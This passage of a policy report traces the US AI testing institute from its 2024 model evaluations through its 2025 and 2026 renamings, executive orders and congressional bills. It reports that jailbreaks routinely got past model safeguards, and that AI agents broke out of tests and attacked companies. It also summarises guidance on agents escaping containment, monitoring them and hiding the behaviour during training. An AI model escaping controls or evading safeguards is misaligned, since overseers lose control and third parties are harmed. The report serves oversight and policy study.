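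Each institute ran its own tests on Sonnet, and the institutes shared their first findings with Anthropic before the release. The tests covered biology, cyber tasks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. To see what the new model added, the testers compared it with the previous Sonnet and with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o.

The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes the procedure. The testers first ran a trial set of tasks, read the results by hand, and adjusted any prompts or software that had held the model back. Only then did they run the full set. In many tasks the model worked as an agent:

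1. The test software sent the model a description of the task, its tools and everything it had done so far.
2. The model replied with its reasoning and a proposed action.
3. The software carried out the action in an isolated environment and added the result to the next prompt.

This loop continued until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

In biology, the American testers used LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, Sonnet scored well below human experts in every category tested except reading tables from research papers. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute chose not to publish its biology findings.

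The cyber results were less clear. The American testers set 40 public hacking challenges, of which Sonnet solved 13 (32.5 percent) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35 percent). The institutes calculated their margin of error by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of tasks. If each challenge is scored as solved or unsolved, Sonnet's margin is √(0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 40), or about 7 percentage points. The 2.5-point gap between the models was therefore too small to show which was the better hacker. On the British institute's own challenges, Sonnet was slightly ahead at the "cybersecurity apprentice" level, with 36 percent against 29.

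NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* also covers AI development, which the American testers measured by asking the model to improve other machine learning models. On a scale where 100 percent is the largest improvement that humans had made, Sonnet averaged 57 percent and the best comparison model averaged 48 percent.

The finding with the most obvious practical importance was that testers could get around the model's safeguards. The American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, and in most cases they worked. The British testers added some of their own and routinely succeeded. Anthropic learned the first findings before it released the model, but the public had to wait until November 19, four weeks after the release. Both institutes noted that other developers' safeguards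 had similar weaknesses.

Experts from the National Security Agency and three other federal bodies helped the American testers evaluate o1, the kind of cooperation that TRAINS was meant to organize. The two institutes' cyber tests gave opposite results. In NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 solved 45 percent of the American challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best comparison model. On the British apprentice-level tasks, o1 solved 36 percent, compared with 46 percent for the best comparison model. The American lead came largely from three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. The testers also had to adapt their software because the version of o1 they received had trouble using tools. A government relying on only one of these tests would have drawn a different conclusion from one relying on the other, which is a reasonable argument for having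 more than one institute.

### The first months under Trump

NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, left at the start of 2025 to lead the American National Standards Institute, a nonprofit. Trump then revoked Biden's order, which cancelled the instruction behind the companies' compulsory reports, but Meyer pointed out that the revocation did not abolish the institute. Dastin reported for Reuters in early February that Trump's plans for the institute were unclear.

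Kelly left on February 5, after about a year as director. The following week, governments met in Paris for the successor to the Bletchley summit, and the American delegation included nobody from the institute. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

The most serious threat came from a personnel policy that had nothing to do with AI. The administration was dismissing federal employees still on probation, which usually lasts for their first year. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. On February 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and described the institute as "gutted". Meyer wrote the next day that it was "effectively done for". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) was more cautious,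 citing some sources who said officials had not yet made a final decision on the scope of the cuts.

Critics of the plan made arguments that the new administration might accept. Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China". Frazier (2025) argued in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* that the cuts would probably delay Trump's own goals for AI. Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing. He had also said he wanted a "light-touch", standards-based approach like the one NIST used in cybersecurity.

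On March 3, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15 percent of the number in the earlier report. Of these, 42 worked on the government's semiconductor program and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). One dismissed employee complained to a reporter that NIST seemed to think a recent court ruling on such firings did not apply to the agency (Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025)).

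The institute survived, contrary to the February reports. But the count of 73 covers only dismissals and leaves out anyone who resigned. Researchers who had spent two weeks expecting to lose their jobs, and who could earn more at a company, had good reason to leave.

### New instructions for partner researchers

In March the changes reached the institute's subject matter, when NIST sent consortium members a revised research agreement. *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a WIRED article republished by EMEA Tribune, compares it with the old one. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It had also dropped developing tools to label synthetic content and trace where content came from, although authenticating AI-generated content had been one of the institute's founding tasks. NIST instead asked members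 to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", and asked one working group for testing tools that would expand America's global position in AI.

Smith (2025) criticized the change as short-sighted and noted that the earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to look for discrimination in what models produce. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, a nonprofit in the consortium, told WIRED that the priorities came more or less straight from the White House and that "rewriting the plan was necessary to continue to exist". WIRED was unsure whether the new wording would much affect what most of the researchers did. That seems fair, since a list of expected skills does not determine anyone's experiments, although researchers can tell from it which results their government partner wants to hear about.

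### The renaming and the new tasks

On June 3, 2025, Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained about censorship in the name of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but he did not name any standard that had limited them. The institute had published voluntary guidance, and in its test reports it had explicitly declined to judge whether a model was fit for release. Carvao (2025) also found his language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick promised both to enforce national security standards and to free companies from them.

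The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* assigned the center six tasks:

- write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons;
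- compare American models with those of adversaries, and follow the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- develop and run tests with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

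The White House added further directives in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which also dealt with open models. Michigan Public (2025) reported that month that the White House also planned to remove references to diversity, climate change and misinformation from Biden-era federal guidelines on AI safety. By May 2026 the government had renegotiated the center's most valuable contracts, those with OpenAI and Anthropic, to reflect both Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

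### Continuity or the end of the safety mission

Of the seven design choices, the legal basis and the host stayed the same. The center was still funded, but its budget did not grow. It continued to have access to models under the revised agreements, and it kept publishing work, including an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At least some of the technical staff remained. By May 2026, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies.

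The mandate and leadership changed, and some parts of the original arrangement ended. The most important of these was the requirement for companies to report on their most powerful models, which had been the only compulsory source of information. Work on fairness and on authenticating content also lost official support.

A less visible loss is work on the third danger in Biden's order, a model that escapes human control by deceiving people. WIRED described testing whether models could become deceptive as part of the institute's original job. Lutnick does not mention the subject in his statement. His list of risks begins with "such as", so it doesn't rule out these tests, but a manager with few staff will probably assign people to the risks the Secretary named. The UK institute, by contrast, kept its research on loss of control.

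Supporters of the center stressed continuity. On behalf of Carson's group, MacKenzie described the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as the institute's core mission under a new name. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to write the center into law, later said that the two bodies had "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk. Critics saw a break. One researcher in the consortium told WIRED that the administration had removed safety and fairness from its values. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the center was more interested in making other countries follow America than in cooperating with them, though it conceded that the original institute had also served American dominance.

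The two sides mean different things by the safety mission. If it means measuring whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network, the mission continued. The four areas in the 2024 Sonnet test did not include bias or misinformation, so the testers could keep doing most of their old work under Lutnick's list. If the mission also includes protecting people from discrimination and fake content, the government abandoned that part between March and June 2025. The continuity view better describes the laboratory's daily work, while the critics are closer on its official purpose. When a body's purpose depends on a minister's statement, a change in that purpose can change its daily work fairly quickly.

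Lutnick announced a transformation but left most of the testing in place, whereas Kyle had played down the change to the UK institute. The new name let Lutnick claim a Biden-era body as his own and keep it without appearing to endorse Biden's policy.

The center had no statutory footing. It survived 2025 because no one with the power to close it decided to do so, but Lutnick was able to rewrite its mandate in a press statement. Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told Obernolte's committee that he supported putting the center into law but wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he considered NIST's real strength. If that focus came at the expense of testing, it would be a larger change than the renaming, because a center that only writes standards has little need for early access to models.

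## The United States in 2026: new testing agreements, a halt to published evaluations and a second renaming

The US center changed in 2026 without any vote in Congress. It gained access to models from three more developers and then lost permission to publish what it found. Two directors left between April and July, and the center was renamed for the second time in the autumn.

### April and May: a four-day director and three new agreements

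Collin Burns, the director who left after four days in April, had previously worked at Anthropic. Axios gives no reason for his removal. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose" (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). That dispute may have counted against Burns, and so may the fact that he would have overseen tests of Anthropic's models.

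His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, worked for three years as a vice president at the research organization MITRE, and then advised the deputy commerce secretary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

In May, soon after Fall took over, the Commerce Department announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They let the center assess models before and after release and do related research. Elon Musk's xAI had stayed out of the original institute's research consortium, so its signature suggests that the center had become more acceptable to some companies since 2023. The companies also had a new reason to cooperate, because the press had reported a day before the announcement that the administration was considering an executive order that might require clearance for new models.

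The Decoder reported at the time that the center had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Its supporters cite far fewer public reports, mainly on the two joint tests of 2024 and on Chinese models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The center had published some results voluntarily, and its superiors could stop publication without breaking a contract.

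### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2. He had called off an earlier signing, saying he didn't want the government to slow innovation (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model instead of 30. The administration had also reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026).

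The part of the order that matters most to the center is section 3, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It put three bodies in charge of reviewing advanced models: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the defense department, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Homeland Security. They had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning a set of secret tests of what models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefense. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers. A review under the framework would go roughly like this:

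1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other defense officials.
3. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
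4. The developer and the government together choose partners for early access, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on October 1 and to everyone else on November 1, the government's access could start on September 1 at the earliest, two months before the public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer a week.

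NIST has only a consultative role. The three lead bodies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, when they design the benchmarks and the framework, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult NIST about a particular model. The order doesn't mention the US center or cancel its agreements with developers, so since June the government has had two voluntary ways to see a model before release, one through the center and one through the new framework. Some officials told The Wall Street Journal that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

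Section 3(c) states that section 3 does not authorize a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. It does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law or limit agencies' powers under other laws. That same month, for example, the Commerce Department made Anthropic block foreign users from the two strongest models it had. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such an action affects companies' compliance with the order containing section 3. A developer that has seen the government restrict access to a competitor's models may not feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary review.

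Biden's 2023 order required reports from any company that used more than a published amount of computation to train a model. Trump's order uses a classified threshold based on what the model can do. Capability reflects the danger more directly than computation does, since a small model can be better at hacking than a large one. But a developer cannot calculate in advance whether its model will cross a classified threshold. The benchmarks also measure only cyber abilities, whereas Biden's order and the center's mandate include biological and chemical weapons.

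The Congressional Research Service identified other gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. Federal systems that held sensitive details about models would also become a target for attackers. The order came with no new money and left unclear which organizations should do technical work such as building the benchmarks, although the center had staff with relevant experience.

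### The halt to published evaluations

The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that administration officials had directed the center to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's summary that week named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of them. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the date of the instruction is uncertain, but the link to the order suggests that it came in the week after June 2.

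Members of Congress reacted sooner than some later coverage implies. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, on June 26. His office published the letter four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Associated Press dates the first questions from Congress to August. Both dates can be right if the AP did not count Budd's letter, which asked the administration to let the center publish but did not demand an explanation.

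It is also unclear how long the halt was meant to last. The Journal described a pause while the order was being implemented, and the government finished the framework by early August. But the Associated Press wrote on November 8 that the center had stopped publishing its research. Either officials still considered the implementation incomplete, or the pause had become normal practice.

The halt covers model evaluations but not everything the center publishes, since the center released guidance on AI incidents in October. Some evaluations may also have been exempt, because NIST's website has an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The Journal expected the center to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

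The instruction was part of a dispute inside the administration about who should review powerful models. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The center had support outside the administration, including from OpenAI, which had called for strengthening it the week before. Asked about the halt, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

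### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

According to the Journal, the instruction came amid concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Attackers can use published test results to identify a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, or copy a successful jailbreak before the developer has fixed the weakness. If the test questions become public, a developer can train its next model on them, which makes later scores less meaningful. Even in the early joint tests, the UK institute did not publish its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

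Budd (2026) accepted much of this. He praised the NSA's expertise in cybersecurity and agreed that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology. But he favored publication, arguing that open findings help other researchers build better tests and that American AI benefits from a competitive group of independent evaluators. He also argued that the center's public comparisons of Chinese and American models, including its work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the administration to let the center publish "to the extent possible" and to have it work with the NSA.

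Budd wrote that the order let the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, which slightly overstates the director's power. Under the order, the director decides which models are covered, while the agencies share assessments "as appropriate" and no particular person makes the final decision. The order does not tell the center to stop publishing. The halt was a separate decision, which officials could reverse without changing the order.

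The argument for secrecy is strong for an unreleased closed model, because a delay gives the developer time to fix what the testers found. It is much weaker for an open-weight model already on the internet. Attackers can download and test the model themselves, so withholding a report mostly keeps information from the model's potential customers. The American and British institutes showed in 2024 that testers can publish scores and general findings while leaving out the dangerous details. Halting publication of all evaluations goes further than the security concerns require, although a small center that has to clear every report with intelligence officials might not publish much anyway.

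### July to September: a vacant post and an unpublished framework

On July 20 a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed that Fall had resigned. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the center's acting director while still running the rest of NIST. According to Bennet, an official said everyone had understood from the outset that Fall's appointment was interim. Fall had spoken as the center's director in the May announcement, though the official's account may still be true. Raman had reportedly spent several weeks looking at candidates, and the department expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. On November 8 the center still had none.

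The center had no permanent director, so nobody had the sole job of speaking for it while other agencies worked out the new review process. CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that a White House official confirmed in early August that the voluntary framework was complete. The next day, August 4, officials discussed it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and meant to share the details only with selected companies.

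Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from people familiar with the discussions. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should reportedly submit models that are nearly ready for launch, not early versions. During the review, the government would hold the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them, and the developer's own staff would have limited access. A group of administration officials, rather than a single agency, would run the reviews.

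The limit on use by the developer's own staff could be the most important of these details, because companies use unreleased models for their own work and most rules apply only at release. It also makes participation less attractive, since a developer would have to weigh the goodwill it gains in Washington against up to a month of restricted use of its best model.

The exclusion of open-weight models doesn't come from the order, which refers to AI models in general. It leaves developers of open models with fewer obligations, but some of them worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

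Critics on the left and the right objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill on the subject, wanted a civilian agency to oversee advanced models in public view. On September 9, 28 organizations from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen asked Trump to release the framework. In their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of it, but they wanted the standards, requirements and structure to be public, partly because Congress was writing its own rules for the same models.

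By then at least one important model had been reviewed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted its new model, Astra, and that the review had been "productive". The public knows about this review because Altman mentioned it. CBS News pointed out that neither the companies nor the administration have to release a review's results or even disclose that it took place.

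This makes the halt to the center's reports more serious. The benchmarks are classified, the framework is unpublished, and the center can no longer publish its own tests. Outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed easily, passed after changes, or was never tested. They also cannot tell how much of the testing the center's staff now do.

### Executive Order 14434 and the third name

On September 29 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. According to *What’s In A Name* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Arnold & Porter, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now. The order imposes no duties on companies and does not require agencies to rewrite existing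 contracts.

By the following afternoon, NIST had modified its general web page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017). The testing center, until then called CAISI, became CAISSI.

This renaming mattered much less to the center's work than the one in 2025, when Lutnick also gave it a new list of tasks. The 2026 order was about vocabulary throughout the government. A more substantial change could follow, because the president's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" that might replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence. Only Congress can replace the definition, and doing so could affect which systems fall under laws that use the old one.

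### The Super Intelligence Force and a line to the White House

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on October 4, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Trump's previous AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, had been technology investors. Both stepped down earlier in the year, and Sacks now serves on the president's council of science and technology advisers.

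The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started its 120-day work period, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That period ends in mid-February 2027. At its first official meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the council on which Sacks serves. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

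All three overlap with what the center's staff test. The third area also brings back the danger that people lose control of a model, which Lutnick left off his list of risks in 2025. The administration could hardly have left it out after a summer in which AI agents broke out of tests and attacked real companies. But it gave the job of assessing the risk to a presidential advisory council rather than the government's own testing center.

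The center's chain of command has also become less clear. Formally, its officials answer to NIST's director and, through him, to the Commerce Secretary. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. A month earlier, the press had reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials into the White House. The informal arrangement may be a weaker version of that plan or a first step toward it. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

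An informal line can be useful, since the center's findings apparently had little influence on the Commerce Department's decision to block Anthropic's models in June. But it leaves no record of who asked for what. If the center drops a test or softens a conclusion, Congress will have difficulty finding out whether the acting director or someone in the White House made the decision.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, saw the choice of Clayton and Michael as part of a wider pattern. He told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that needs discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Events since June fit his description, as the government has assigned the benchmarks to the NSA, kept the framework confidential, and put an intelligence official in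 charge of the task force.

### The October guidance on incidents

On October 16 the center, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for organizations that train or test AI agents. The National Law Review calls the document the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of these agents. It is mainly meant for organizations that give agents long tasks with little human supervision.

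The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator has imposed. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. An agent that finds a hole in its test environment and breaks into another company's server to complete its task has caused a control incident. If an agent deletes a database because it read a hidden malicious command on a web page, that is an ordinary security problem, because an attacker gave the instruction. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

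The practices are based on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the systems meant to contain them. Developers should give an agent only the access it needs and watch its reasoning and network traffic with monitors the agent cannot reach. They should also plant "canaries", traps that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. After an incident, they should preserve the model's weights and logs, and have people and a model from a different family check the facts. Before restarting, they should verify that the new controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. An incident during training needs extra care, because a badly designed fix could reinforce the behavior or teach the model to hide it.

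The last group of practices concerns reporting. Once companies have met their legal duties, the document encourages them to report incidents and near misses to the center and to a security unit at the NSA. These reports could give the center information that doesn't depend on testing a model before release. But they are voluntary, and a company may hesitate to describe a near miss that nobody outside has noticed.

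The guidance shows that the center can still produce detailed technical work with the security agencies, much as Budd had asked. The public can read how developers should respond when an agent escapes, but because of the publication halt, it cannot read which models the center has found most likely to escape.

### The White House Accord and what remains for government testers

Also on September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (xAI's newer name) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter describes four layers of control that each company should have:

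- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

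The accord is voluntary, although its text suggests that turning the steps into law over time may make sense. Arnold & Porter thinks the accord could have legal effects sooner. A company that publicly promises these controls and then neglects them might face a claim for deceptive practices, and customers could write the same requirements into their contracts.

On December 3, members of the task force and representatives of the six companies agreed on dates. By December 31, 2026, each company is supposed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies only "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date.

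None of the four layers involves a government tester. The accord and the center's testing agreements also do not cover all the same companies. Microsoft has an agreement with the center but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the five companies whose testing agreements the Commerce Department had announced by May. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies set up their own evaluations or hire outsiders to do them.

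One possible answer is for the government to write the standards that auditors apply. This would suit NIST, and Kratsios has said he wants the center to concentrate on standards. But Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on December 3 to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal safeguards. Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The companies could then write the standards, apply them, and pay the auditors who check them. The October guidance at least gives auditors a government text to start from.

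Government testers could also check private auditors' findings. They have classified knowledge that most auditors lack, and they don't depend on the companies for income. After an auditor confirms that a company's monitoring system works as designed, a government team could try to get the model to plan an attack that the designers never considered. This would require the center to keep its early access and skilled staff, and someone in the administration to act on its results.

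The administration has not yet said how it will check whether the companies keep their promises. The schedule is also awkward, because the companies are supposed to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for their controls are due.

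## Money and a statute for the US center: what Congress has tried

Congress has funded the US center since fiscal 2024 without passing a law that establishes it. Members of both parties have tried to pass one in two successive Congresses. In 2026 some of them also drafted rules for private auditors of AI developers. In one version, the center would have licensed those auditors, giving it far more money and power than it has ever had.

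### Ten million dollars a year

The center received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, although no law authorized a program under its name. An authorization isn't strictly necessary, because Congress can fund a small program within a larger agency's budget.

For fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended $81.06 billion for the bill that covers the Commerce and Justice departments, NASA and several science agencies, in its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Another $10 million for the center would be about one eight-thousandth of that. The committee's summary of the same bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that enforces export controls.

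The House and Senate must agree on the same bill before a committee's recommendation can become an appropriation. When they are late, Congress usually passes a stopgap law that funds agencies at roughly the previous year's rate. For the center, that would mean continuing at about $10 million a year.

### The bills of 2024

Two bills in 2024 would have established the institute in law. In July, the Senate commerce committee approved the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill led by Maria Cantwell. In September, the House science committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who is still trying to write the center into law. He wanted to call the body the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, which left out the word "safety" nine months before Lutnick removed it from the institute's name.

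Neither bill reached a vote in the full House or Senate before that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, so both lapsed. Time was short because both committees had acted in the second half of an election year. The president-elect had also promised to repeal Biden's order behind the institute, so Republican leaders probably saw little reason to protect it in the weeks before he took office.

Several members tried again in 2026. In April, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, included a section on the center in the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), and a Senate bill in the current Congress has a subtitle on an AI center. Obernolte's new bill has advanced no further than his old one, though it won more votes in committee. Its text is still the best guide to what a statute would probably look like.

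### What H.R. 9363 would establish

Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, on June 18, 2026, with one Democrat and three Republicans. A week later the House Science Committee replaced its text with a revised version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

The bill gives the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in NIST, and three months to appoint a director with suitable experience. The name would keep the initials CAISI, which the center was using at the time. The bill does not mention the existing center or transfer its staff and agreements, so the Secretary would have to transfer them. It allows but does not require the Secretary to study whether to move the center elsewhere in the department or make it a separate agency.

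The director's duties are mostly the work the center already does:

- test AI systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, which US law defines as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea;
- assess and improve defenses against attacks such as jailbreaks, tampering, and the copying of a model through its outputs;
- help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards, and check whether companies adopt them and what stops them;
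- track how the abilities of American and adversary systems compare.

The director must set up a process for making voluntary agreements with developers to test their systems. These agreements can cover classified or unclassified evaluations of risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Companies located in an adversary country cannot sign one, but the center can still test their models without their help.

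H.R. 9363 would require the director and several other agencies to publish, within 180 days, a definition of the systems it covers, based on their characteristics and capabilities. A developer could read that definition and judge for itself whether a model met it. Trump's June order, by contrast, left the threshold for its reviews to a classified process.

The director would also get a place in any interagency discussion of AI policy that the president's office convenes, and could send findings directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. This clause may be the most useful in the bill, because the center now sends its findings through NIST and the Commerce Department, or through whatever informal arrangement the White House prefers at the time.

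### Publication, pay and expiry

The bill allows the director to publish any evaluation after NIST's usual internal review, but doesn't require it. Information that developers hand over is exempt from public records requests, the center cannot publish it without their consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government may use it to regulate the activity it concerns.

The bill doesn't specify whether a test result counts as information from the developer, so it is unclear how these rules fit together. If it does count, a company that shares an unreleased model with the center could veto the report. The center would have more freedom to report on a model it had downloaded from the internet, since the developer wouldn't have given it anything.

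The Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the Vice President's official salary, a little under $300,000. Fifteen people at that rate would cost about $4.5 million a year before benefits, less than a quarter of the $20 million the bill authorizes annually. The pay would be well below what a leading developer offers, but it would help recruit people who want to do the work and can't afford to take the usual government salary.

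The bill gives the director no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. It lets the center exchange information and staff with foreign institutes, except those in adversary countries. The Secretary would have to report every year to two congressional committees on the center's budget, goals, staff shortages and the new capabilities it expects from AI systems.

The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in total, but the whole section expires five years after it becomes law. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the section would expire in December 2031, less than three months into fiscal 2032. The center would then have no statute for most of the last year of authorized funding. It would not necessarily close, because the Secretary could keep it running without a statute, as now. But to keep the statute, its supporters would have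 to persuade Congress to renew it before it expired.

### The 29-0 vote and the missing $80 million

The House Science Committee approved the bill on June 25, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The committee gave the vote as 29-0. By voice vote, members added work on standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their outputs, and assessments of AI systems that do AI research on their own.

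Obernolte himself proposed amendments to raise the authorization to $100 million and let the center hire as many technical experts as it needed, then withdrew both. On the funding, FedScoop reported, he explained that nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the increase. In July Obernolte told Kratsios that the center would really need "closer to $100 million a year", and Kratsios agreed that it could use more resources.

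The bill's sponsor, the committee's leading Democrat and the president's science adviser all wanted more money for the center, but the committee approved only $20 million, twice the current budget. The larger sum would be ten times the current budget and slightly more than the UK institute's estimated budget. Obernolte's explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because an authorization is only a ceiling, and a higher one would not have committed Congress to spending the money.

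Lofgren also withdrew an amendment on appropriations and the "reimbursement of loans". It may have referred to the $10 million federal loan that the center received for two years of work. Repaying that loan from the center's normal budget would take a full year's appropriation at the current level.

NIST might also have to divide its money among more programs. Seven of the ten bills the committee approved at that meeting would give NIST new work, including a national database of AI flaws, templates for documenting models, and research on authenticating AI-generated content. NIST had dropped that last subject from its partners' research agreements in 2025. H.R. 9363 would sensibly require the center to avoid duplicating NIST's other AI work, but these programs would still compete for the same appropriation and experts.

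### H.R. 9363 tested against the events of 2026

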